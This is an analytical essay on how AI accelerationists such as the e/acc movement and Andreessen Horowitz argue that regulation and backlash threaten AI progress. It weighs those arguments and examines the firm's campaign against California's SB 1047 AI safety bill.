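# How accelerationists view regulation and backlash as a threat to AI progress

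## Who are the accelerationists, and what do they want?

Accelerationists believe that artificial intelligence is an immense good and that people should develop it as fast as they can. They think politics could stop that development through restrictive laws, safety campaigns and public backlash.

Two groups make most of the case that regulation and backlash threaten AI progress. One is effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a few other pseudonymous Twitter users began in 2022. The other is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Silicon Valley venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Both borrow from Nick Land, a British philosopher who described capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence long before today's chatbots.

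### How e/acc began

In May 2022 an account under the name Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, the account's owner later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost". The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the risks of AI. The founders, many of whom worked at large technology companies, had met in late-night audio chats on Twitter during the pandemic, where they complained about timid employers and an industry ashamed of itself. The group wrote up one of those conversations as a blog post, and on July 10, 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

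Beff Jezos stayed anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. Fortune reported the identification that month in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023). In a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon confirmed that the reporters had compared his voice in old talks with the voice on the audio chats. He had studied black holes and then quantum machine learning before he quit, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. His company, Extropic, designs chips that use thermodynamics to run AI models, and it had raised about $14 million in seed funding by December 2024, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. Verdon therefore sells thermodynamic hardware for AI while arguing from thermodynamics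 that the world needs far more AI. He concedes that this biases him, though the bias doesn't make him wrong.

E/acc had a political purpose early on, which probably grew as AI became a bigger political issue. Verdon now says that opposing regulation was a goal from the start. In a 2026 interview for the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he told the documentary maker John Greer that he had set out to shift opinion because policy follows opinion, and that he wanted to keep governments from over-regulating AI. "And we won, right?" he added. "At least for now." His earlier accounts are more about morale. He wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes, and in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, there was hardly any AI law to fight. Still, the *Notes* of that July already contain a complaint about over-regulation, aimed at the effective altruists who opposed human-level AI.

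### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a string of bullet points, thick with jargon, and it takes some work to lay it out as an argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Living things keep themselves going by taking in free energy (energy that can do work) and giving it off as heat. Matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at this, a process that the physicist Jeremy England named dissipative adaptation.
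2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy, and turns it into more entropy, are exponentially more probable than the alternatives. Copying oneself is one way to capture more, so evolution is a special case.
3. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, because a creature that spots patterns can find resources without waiting for a lucky mutation.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets move resources toward the useful ones, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
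5. A population adapts at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, a result of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Central control and heavy regulation suppress variance and so slow adaptation.
6. People should therefore help the process along, toward larger and smarter civilizations that capture ever more energy.

The claim about probable futures relies on a fluctuation theorem, a result about systems far from equilibrium. In its simplest form, the theorem compares the probability of a microscopic process with that of the same process running backward. The ratio of the two is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to be reversed. But because the theorem only compares a path with its own reversal, it can't be used to rank two different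 futures by how much energy they burn. That would also require knowing how easily each one gets started. Verdon told Fridman that life is "a sort of fire", and this comparison raises a second difficulty, because nobody thinks a burning forest is a higher achievement than a living one, even though it gives off heat much faster.

Verdon now puts more weight on persistence. He wants a civilization to capture free energy and last, and he measures success on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, the rating is K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Humanity rates a little above 0.7, and each whole step up means ten billion times more power.

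The argument's political conclusions depend mostly on the point about variance. Hsu, who is largely on Verdon's side, raised the obvious objection that Verdon's opponents would gladly accept as much variance as they could get, provided the chance of something going terribly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that one can't make that trade, because disruptive innovation comes from the same improbable extremes. That may be right about start-ups. When a hundred of them try odd things and ninety fail, the other ten and their imitators carry on. But Fisher's result describes a population in which some members survive to reproduce, and the accident that worries AI safety researchers would leave no survivors for selection to act on. So the argument from variance counts against rules in general only if one already believes that AI can't cause such an accident, which was the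 point in dispute.

The argument also moves from what is to what ought to be. Every step before the last describes how matter, animals and markets behave. In the last, Beff Jezos and bayeslord tell people what to do by appealing to the "will of the universe", which e/acc "aims to follow". As David Hume argued, facts can't establish a duty without a premise about what is worth wanting. A reader who commented under the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that nature means her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor's advice would be monstrous even if the ecology were correct.

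Verdon argues that the usual alternatives are worse. Pleasure and pain, he told Hsu, are only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and anyone who maximizes pleasure ends up with slot machines and drugs. He would rather maximize survival directly, using a quantity that physicists can measure. But being measurable doesn't make a quantity good. He also argues that we must "accelerate or die", because those who slow down will lose out to those who don't. This argument is stronger and also more modest, since it is only advice for people who want to survive, and one can accept or reject it without any thermodynamics.

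The argument from physics also fits poorly with the fear of regulation. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) attacked the movement for presenting a technological imperative as inevitable, and Verdon says that nobody has the power to stop progress. He is best read as making two separate claims. The first is that someone somewhere will accelerate over cosmic stretches of time. The second is that this civilization might still shut its laboratories this century and, in his own example, get hit by an asteroid it could have deflected. The two are consistent, but the physics supports only the first. The second is a political claim and needs evidence about laws, courts and voters.

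### Andreessen and his manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, 2023, Andreessen (2023) argues for acceleration without appealing to thermodynamics. He believes that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that markets produce technology best. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", which is very close to what Beff Jezos and bayeslord had written, but he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

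Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, a rule that blocks a useful product mostly hurts the public and only slightly the company. This is the best argument in the document, but companies also don't bear all of the harm they do to outsiders, and the 2% figure doesn't measure that harm.

In a section near the end titled "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list includes stagnation, bureaucracy, central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture (rules that end up serving established firms) and the precautionary principle (holding back a new technology until it is shown to be safe). He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, which he thinks goes by names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics"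 and "trust and safety". People who work in these areas will probably feel that he is attacking them as well as their ideas. He adds that slowing AI will lead to deaths.

In place of footnotes, Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists more than fifty "patron saints", among them Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Two anonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first, but only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts ahead of the letters. Still, a billionaire investor had listed them alongside Hayek, and e/acc was no longer only a joke among engineers.

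### One camp, several aims

Andreessen and Verdon want the same laws, or lack of laws, for rather different reasons. Andreessen focuses on people: he wants there to be 50 billion of them, rich and with plenty of energy, and he insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. He also makes the conventional foreign policy argument that technologically weak democracies lose to "their autocratic rivals". He names no country, but in American arguments about AI the rival is nearly always China. These themes suit his venture capital firm, which makes its money from young companies that grow quickly in open markets.

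Verdon's hopes extend to machines. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and hold that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. In 2026, Hsu asked him what he would say to someone who is attached to "this ape body" and for whom no superior successor could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the attachment, since evolution selects for it, but asked people to look at all lifelike matter impartially. He said humans might stay as they are and fade out, engineer their genes, or merge with machines. He expected all three to happen and said he was at peace with that.

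He has softened a little on policy. He told Greer that he used to favor pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is important, and that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI". But he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope, and for now he prefers none. The year before, in *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he and the investor Reid Hoffman had argued that slowing AI is riskier than speeding it up. He also admits that Beff Jezos is an "instrumental character", whom he deliberately placed at one extreme of the debate because social media rewards extremes. His interviews are therefore a better guide to his views than his posts.

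Others take more moderate positions. In April 2026, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* set Verdon against Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes Buterin's rival program, d/acc, as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Even bayeslord has said that e/acc has no quarrel with people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans want, though he prefers to call it reliability engineering. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

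### "Decels" and "doomers"

Accelerationists dismissively call anyone who wants AI slowed a "decel", short for decelerationist. A typical decel might be someone who signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Accelerationists use "doomer" for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. The typical doomer is a researcher or writer in the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about such risks for two decades.

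The two words overlap, and neither is precise. A person can expect disaster but think a pause is hopeless, or want AI slowed to protect jobs without ever thinking about extinction. Many of the people called these names are enthusiastic about nuclear power and most other new technology. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* even applied "decel" to Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported.

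Some onlookers warned early that this way of talking could backfire. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders, in an exchange that The New Atlantis records, "You are freaking people out", and said they were driving non-profits to agitate for regulation. That October the columnist Ezra Klein, whom Mollman quotes, called such politics "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for the public turns the public against growth. Verdon believes in "hyperstition", the idea that people help bring about the futures they dwell on, and he accuses the doomers of summoning the disaster they fear. If he is right, accelerationists who dwell on their fear of regulators should also help bring about regulation.

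### Frontier progress and diffusion

Whether politics can stall AI depends largely on whether "AI" means frontier progress or diffusion. Frontier progress is improvement in the best models, and diffusion is the spread of AI through the economy as hospitals, law firms and factories put it to use. Slowing one need not slow the other. A government could cap the computing power used to train a new model while offices kept adopting the models already on sale. If a medical board forbade doctors to rely on AI for diagnosis, labs could still train new models. But sales pay for research and better models have more uses, so a long freeze in one would probably slow the other eventually.

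Andreessen's promises depend on both. An AI system that can design a cure saves nobody until hospitals are allowed to use it. Verdon's goal of climbing the Kardashev scale depends more on the frontier, but he also worries about concentrated control of AI, which neither term quite covers. When he told Hsu that he wants "AI diffusion", he meant that many separate owners should hold powerful AI, so that no company or state can dominate the rest. His worst fear is a world government that absorbs the leading laboratories and persuades everybody else that they can't be trusted with the technology, and he said he would rather die than let that happen. Frontier models might still improve under such a government, at least for a while.

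## By what routes could regulation and activism stall AI, in their view?

Accelerationists tend to treat several different fears about politics as one. Some laws would stop companies from building better models, while others would only decide who owns the models or who may use them. Accelerationists see all of these fears as urgent because they claim that delaying AI would do harm.

### The cost of delay

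In his manifesto, Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder." When Pethokoukis asked him to defend that line in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he cited the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. People hear about a patient killed by a faulty machine but not about one who dies because a cure came too late, and Andreessen thinks the second death is as bad as a shooting.

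The word "murder" is too broad, since it would also apply to an investor who backs a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria drug. But one can reject the word and still accept that deaths from delay count, even though no one can name the victims.

Suppose that delaying AI by a year leads to D deaths and that a catastrophe would kill N people. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than D/N. If D is 1 million and N is 8 billion (figures chosen only for illustration), the threshold is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save as many lives as eighty years of delay would lose. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and even if AI that arrived a year sooner would save every one of them, the threshold would rise only to 0.75 percentage points.

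So the argument works only if the risk of catastrophe is negligible, or if delay would do nothing to reduce it. Andreessen holds both.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI isn't alive, so it doesn't want anything, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

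But a machine can be dangerous without being alive, just as a chess program can beat you without wanting anything in the way an animal does. The researchers Andreessen was answering worry about a system that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill, which could harm people whether or not the system really "wants" the goal. Another investor made roughly this reply in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, and complained that Andreessen had mostly psychoanalyzed the people who were worried. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen says AI can't want anything but also promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he didn't think Andreessen had given a reason for that view.

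Andreessen makes a stronger argument when he asks what would falsify the prediction of disaster and how anyone would know that the danger zone was close. If nobody can answer, a pause has no natural end, and the harm it does grows every year. Still, a risk that nobody can measure might easily be larger than 1 in 8,000. His confidence that people will stay in control is also hard to test in advance.

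His other claim is that delay would achieve nothing. AI is "math and code", he writes, and anyone can learn to build it from free courses, so only a world government that watched every computer could hold it back. If America slowed down, China would carry on. Mollman (2023) reported him saying that the same Washington official talks very differently about AI once China comes up. This is the more promising of his two claims, although the point about free courses fits small models better than frontier ones, which require warehouses full of scarce chips.

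### Baptists and bootleggers

A safety law might also hurt AI without banning anything, if large companies use it to keep out small ones. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described how this works in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had looked for costly rules to eliminate and was surprised that some of the regulated companies feared he would succeed.

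He explained it with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported them because they then had Sunday's customers to themselves. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and officials were content because a simple ban is easy to administer.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a "cartel" of government-approved companies, safe from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but which left those banks much bigger, though some had already grown by taking over failing rivals during the crisis. Other accelerationists have since made the same charge. In October 2025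 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

The theory helps explain who supports a rule, but not whether the rule is good. Andreessen concedes this and promises to judge the arguments on their merits. He then stretches the theory to cover safety researchers, on the grounds that they are paid. Yandle's bootleggers profited because the bars were shut, while a university researcher on a grant gets nothing comparable from a licensing law. If a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, an investor with a portfolio of AI companies is one too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies the theory to deregulation. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*,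 Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen says he heard about the cartel from the Biden administration. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had advised him in meetings that May not to fund AI start-ups, because a few large companies would build the technology under government control. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings were a key reason he endorsed Trump.

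Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputes this account. When Weiss put it to him, he said, "I don't think it's true". In Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he says that he and other companies did sit in rooms with the administration but never heard any such plan. Altman is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI would surely have been in the cartel. But Horowitz's words from July 2024, two months after the meetings, also sound milder than Andreessen's later story. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him complaining that the White House people think "they know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to field big models. The view he attributes to them sounds like a forecast, perhaps a smug one, rather than an order.

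In a July 2024 podcast with Horowitz, Andreessen warned that Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI" (Fortune, 2024). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says the order told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. This is a burden, probably a heavier one for a small company than for Google, but the order set no limit on how many companies could build AI. Officials may have said more in private than they put in the order, but unless someone produces a record of the meetings, we have only two men's conflicting accounts of what was said.

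Even if the cartel story is right, it isn't obvious that AI would slow down. Yandle ended his article by observing that bootleggers and Baptists had agitated for a century or more and "the saloon is still with us". One of his examples, AT&T, is closer to AI. Regulation protected the company's telephone monopoly for decades, until microwave links, satellites and computers gave competitors a way around it. Meanwhile, its laboratories invented the transistor. Research did fine under the monopoly, but customers had to wait for cheaper calls and a choice of equipment.

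An AI cartel might likewise release better models every year while charging high prices and facing no open-source alternatives. Andreessen would answer that companies get lazy when no start-up threatens them, which is true in many industries, but the members of this cartel would presumably keep competing with one another and with China. Regulatory capture looks like more of a threat to diffusion, and to the start-ups that venture capital firms fund, than to frontier progress.

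### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is accelerationists' favorite example of a technology that politics stopped. As Andreessen tells it, President Nixon called in the early 1970s for a thousand new reactors but also created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then approved no new plant for forty years. He says America could have had a carbon-free electric grid by now. He adds that millions of people die each year from smoke because they lack modern energy and burn wood and other fuels at home, though more American reactors probably wouldn't have helped most of them.

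But the commission kept licensing reactors already under construction into the 1990s, and for most of the long gap no utility applied to build a new one. Utilities had begun to cancel orders well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had forecast and high interest rates made slow projects more expensive. Fear of the regulators was probably another reason they didn't apply.

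Studies of reactor costs also find causes besides regulation. In a 2020 paper in Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed five decades of American data. They found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as labor supervision, rather than standard reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs, since extra inspections and redesigns during construction are counted as labor, which makes its share of the increase hard to isolate.

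Comparing countries helps a little in judging how much regulation was to blame. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs had risen sharply, while costs in many other countries rose much less, and South Korea's fell. South Korea regulates its reactors too, so regulation as such can't be what ruined the American industry, although the way Americans regulated might be. The accelerationists' argument requires only that regulation added enough to costs to finish off a technology that was already struggling.

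The comparison with nuclear power may not hold for AI. A utility that found nuclear power too expensive could burn coal and sell the same electricity, but a company that finds frontier AI too expensive has no such substitute. Builders also need a site and a license for each reactor, whereas an AI developer can copy a finished model almost for free. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that software and microchips got a "free pass" for decades because they were too small, or too immaterial, to frighten anybody. AI is losing that advantage because data centers are enormous buildings that need power lines and local permits.

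The precedent raises two other problems for accelerationists. France went on building reactors after American utilities had stopped ordering them, so the example shows that one country can abandon a technology but offers little evidence about whether the whole world can. And Andreessen blames "fearmongering", but real accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl contributed to the fear. A safety advocate could use the same history to argue that an accident is the surest way to bring on a backlash against AI.

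### Control in a few hands

Verdon thinks who controls AI matters as much as how fast it improves. He worries that only large companies can easily afford to follow safety rules. A government that wanted to control AI would then need to pressure only a handful of firms, and everyone else would have to rely on models that someone far away could censor or switch off.

His remedies all involve distributing AI widely. In his interview with Reason, he discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", modeled on the American right to bear arms, which many of its defenders see as a check on the state. He also argued that open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, doesn't need regulation. Adams and Hoffman (2024) interviewed him on topics including an "AI Bill of Rights" in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. He presents his chip company, Extropic, as part of the answer, since people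 can't own powerful AI if they can't afford the machines that run it.

Andreessen has a similar fear about speech. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he thinks restrictions on its output will spread from material that nearly everyone wants banned to ordinary political opinion, as he believes social media rules did. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". But companies sometimes reverse such rules. In January 2025 Meta, on whose board he sits, dropped its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on speech.

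Verdon's analogy is weak here because the right to bear arms doesn't come close to covering nerve gas. If a model could help its owner make a pandemic virus, giving everyone a copy wouldn't balance power between citizens and the state, because an attacker would need to succeed only once. Andreessen replies that making bioweapons is already a crime and that defenders will have AI too. The point about defenders works fairly well for hacking, where a tool that finds a security hole can also help patch it, but less well for viruses, because even a perfect vaccine takes months to manufacture and administer.

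Rules also don't have to apply to everyone. Altman told Weiss that safety rules on the most powerful systems should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". Accelerationists can fairly respond that start-ups will be able to train in a few years what only giants can train today, so a fixed threshold would catch more and more people. But a legislature can raise the threshold, and the price of chips concentrates frontier AI in a few companies with or without safety rules.

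Besides, central control can be fast. The American government monopolized the atomic bomb and built it in about three years. People who call for safety laws are also not the only source of the threat. Techdirt reports that by mid-2026 the Trump administration, which Andreessen and Horowitz had supported, was deciding which models companies could release.

### Technology that nobody may use

Andreessen now seems to put more weight on a different obstacle, the legal limits on how fast some industries can change. On November 16, 2026, he spoke at a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, as co-leader of a task force on jobs and productivity for the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) reports that he predicted both "utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's effect on the economy. Technology and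 media change quickly, he said, but health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". AI might therefore destroy few jobs and also do little for growth.

He has long argued this. In 2023 he told Pethokoukis that a four-year college degree was on its way to costing a million dollars, while a wall-sized television was heading for a hundred. He attributes the difference to regulation. Economists have another explanation, called Baumol's cost disease. A teacher or nurse can't easily serve ten times as many people as before, but schools and hospitals must still pay wages that compete with those in industries where output per worker has soared, so their prices would rise even without regulation. On this account, AI might be what these sectors need if it can do some of the teaching and nursing, and it would then matter a great deal whether the law allows that.

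Some health systems already use AI. At the same conference, Erik Wexler, who runs the large nonprofit health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some of his doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Transcription is an easy case because a doctor still makes every decision. A law that reserves diagnosis or prescription for licensed humans would hold back far more valuable uses.

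All of this concerns diffusion, not frontier progress, but it weakens Andreessen's argument that delaying AI would lead to deaths. By his own account, saving those lives depends at least as much on medical regulators as on AI researchers. If the law will keep new treatments from patients for years anyway, a year's pause at the frontier would cause fewer deaths than he claimed, and even a tiny cut in the risk of catastrophe would justify it.

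### Why would an unstoppable force need defending?

In the manifesto, Andreessen describes an upward spiral of technology and markets that "never ends" and has run for centuries despite "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people have a duty to fight for a better one. It's odd to fear that some nonprofits and a state legislature could stall AI if centuries of opposition haven't stopped the spiral.

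He answers this best in his interview with Pethokoukis, where he says that most people love new technology but a small elite makes policy, and its members are "in a position to cause progress to stop". They can block it in some fields while it continues in others. For fifty years it continued in chips and software, while reactors, housing and hospitals got stuck. The economy kept growing, but productivity rose at only about half its earlier rate. On this view, growth in general is very hard to stop, but any one country can easily stop a particular technology, and AI is next. He is probably too quick to see a technology as blocked. His example at the time was SpaceX's Starship rocket, which he said officials might hold on its launchpad for months because of a bird, but it flew that November.

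The answer is coherent, but it undermines much of Andreessen's case that delay is futile. If a determined elite can stop a technology with ordinary laws and agencies, then a pause on AI doesn't require a world government. He can't consistently tell safety advocates that nobody could stop AI and also warn his allies that those advocates are about to stop it. He can resolve the contradiction by saying that activists could stop AI in America but not in China, but then his case depends almost entirely on what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down.

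## What did Andreessen Horowitz do to stop SB 1047 and later laws, and were its warnings right?

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz fought its first big battle over an AI safety law, against SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The firm's predictions about the bill were specific enough to check. It was right about several drafting flaws but mostly wrong about start-ups.

### What the bill required

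The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at ordinary cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further) took on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

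SB 1047 required developers of covered models to guard them against theft, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety plan. Before releasing a model, developers had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They couldn't release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill didn't require a license to train a model or limit a model's size.

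### The campaign

Andreessen Horowitz appealed to founders and voters as well as legislators. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, June 2024), a partner at the firm called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and dismissed the safety concerns behind it as largely science fiction. He asked readers to phone their assembly member and complain on Twitter. The firm also hired a lobbying company co-founded by Jason Kinney, a longtime friend of Governor Gavin Newsom.

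On July 1 the senator wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and to Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused them of spreading falsehoods through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, and complained that neither had sent him detailed proposals for improving the bill. Four days later, in their essay "The Little Tech Agenda", Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to back politicians of either party who took their side.

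Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener on August 2 in a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it knew the industry well and had a lot to lose.

### Start-ups and the threshold

The firm argued that the $100 million floor wouldn't protect start-ups, because even young ones "routinely" spend more than that on training. As evidence, it said many had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a start-up that raises $150 million must also pay for salaries, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers, and it may train several models. The bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one model. Even a developer who spent more than $100 million on a new model was exempt if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

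xAI, a company in the firm's own portfolio, was a better example. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in it in 2024. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which outside researchers estimate took several times 10^26 operations to train, so xAI would have had to comply when it was less than two years old. But it had raised billions of dollars by then, and both Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

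The firm also predicted that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year, noting that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. It counted three models as already covered, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, which it said exceeded 3×10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and these were new models, for which the threshold was 10^26. As Wiener had pointed out, no publicly released model had reached that level, so the correct starting count was zero. The growth in compute was still a fair concern, since at that rate the successor to a model trained with 5×10^25 operations would cross the threshold in about six months.

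The firm's other reason for expecting the bill to cover start-ups was that computers would get cheaper, but under the bill's cost test, cheaper chips would have taken models of a given size out of the bill. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price falls below $1.44 an hour, the same training run costs less than $100 million and its developer is exempt.

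Better algorithms have the same effect, and two years later the threshold looked too high rather than too low. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong noted that the largest may have used more. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, so nobody can count exactly how many models SB 1047 would have covered by now. But if most models from one of the world's best-funded laboratories fall below the threshold, the bill can't have been about to cover many start-ups.

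Midha correctly predicted that better algorithms would soon let smaller models match one trained with 10^26 operations. But he concluded that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models", when better algorithms leave fewer developers with a reason to cross it.

The firm can still argue that regulators will want to lower the compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Andreessen Horowitz had complained in its letter that a new state office could change the thresholds as it pleased. Under the final bill, a state agency could change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100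 million threshold.

### Perjury and lawsuits

When the firm wrote its letter, the bill required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Midha had warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance the state of the art. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model wouldn't count.

Andreessen Horowitz mostly conceded this. But it argued that an officer who has to describe the likely size of very uncertain dangers can't know what to include, and will let lawyers pad the document with every risk they can think of. The point about padding is plausible, since the lists of risks in companies' stock market filings are often padded in this way.

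Wiener removed the penalty of perjury on August 15, one of many changes that Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. A senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance, and a false statement could still break existing law, so the padding would probably have survived the amendment.

The firm was closer to the truth than Wiener on civil liability. He had written that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But an August amendment limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent danger, a limit the bill would not have needed if it had already required a catastrophe.

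Several other changes also answered the firm's letter:

- The firm had called the bill's standard of "reasonable assurance" vague. Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care", which courts have long applied in negligence cases.
- He abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division, the office whose powers the firm had called unchecked, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.
- He deleted the passage that named the shutdown or deletion of a model as a remedy, though a court could still issue an injunction.
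- The final bill kept safety plans and audit reports out of reach of public records requests, through which the firm feared competitors would obtain secrets.

Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, dismissed the August changes as window dressing. That seems unfair, because the firm had asked for many of them.

### Open models

When a company releases an open model, it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and can't take them back. Midha predicted that the legal risks would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed".

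Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about what the industry called the kill switch, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. In his July letter, Wiener wrote that the requirement applied only to models developers still controlled, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz replied in August that the text still covered every model above the threshold, whether or not its developer controlled it, and exempted only modified copies. The firm was probably right about the wording, because the final text extends that exemption to the models themselves.

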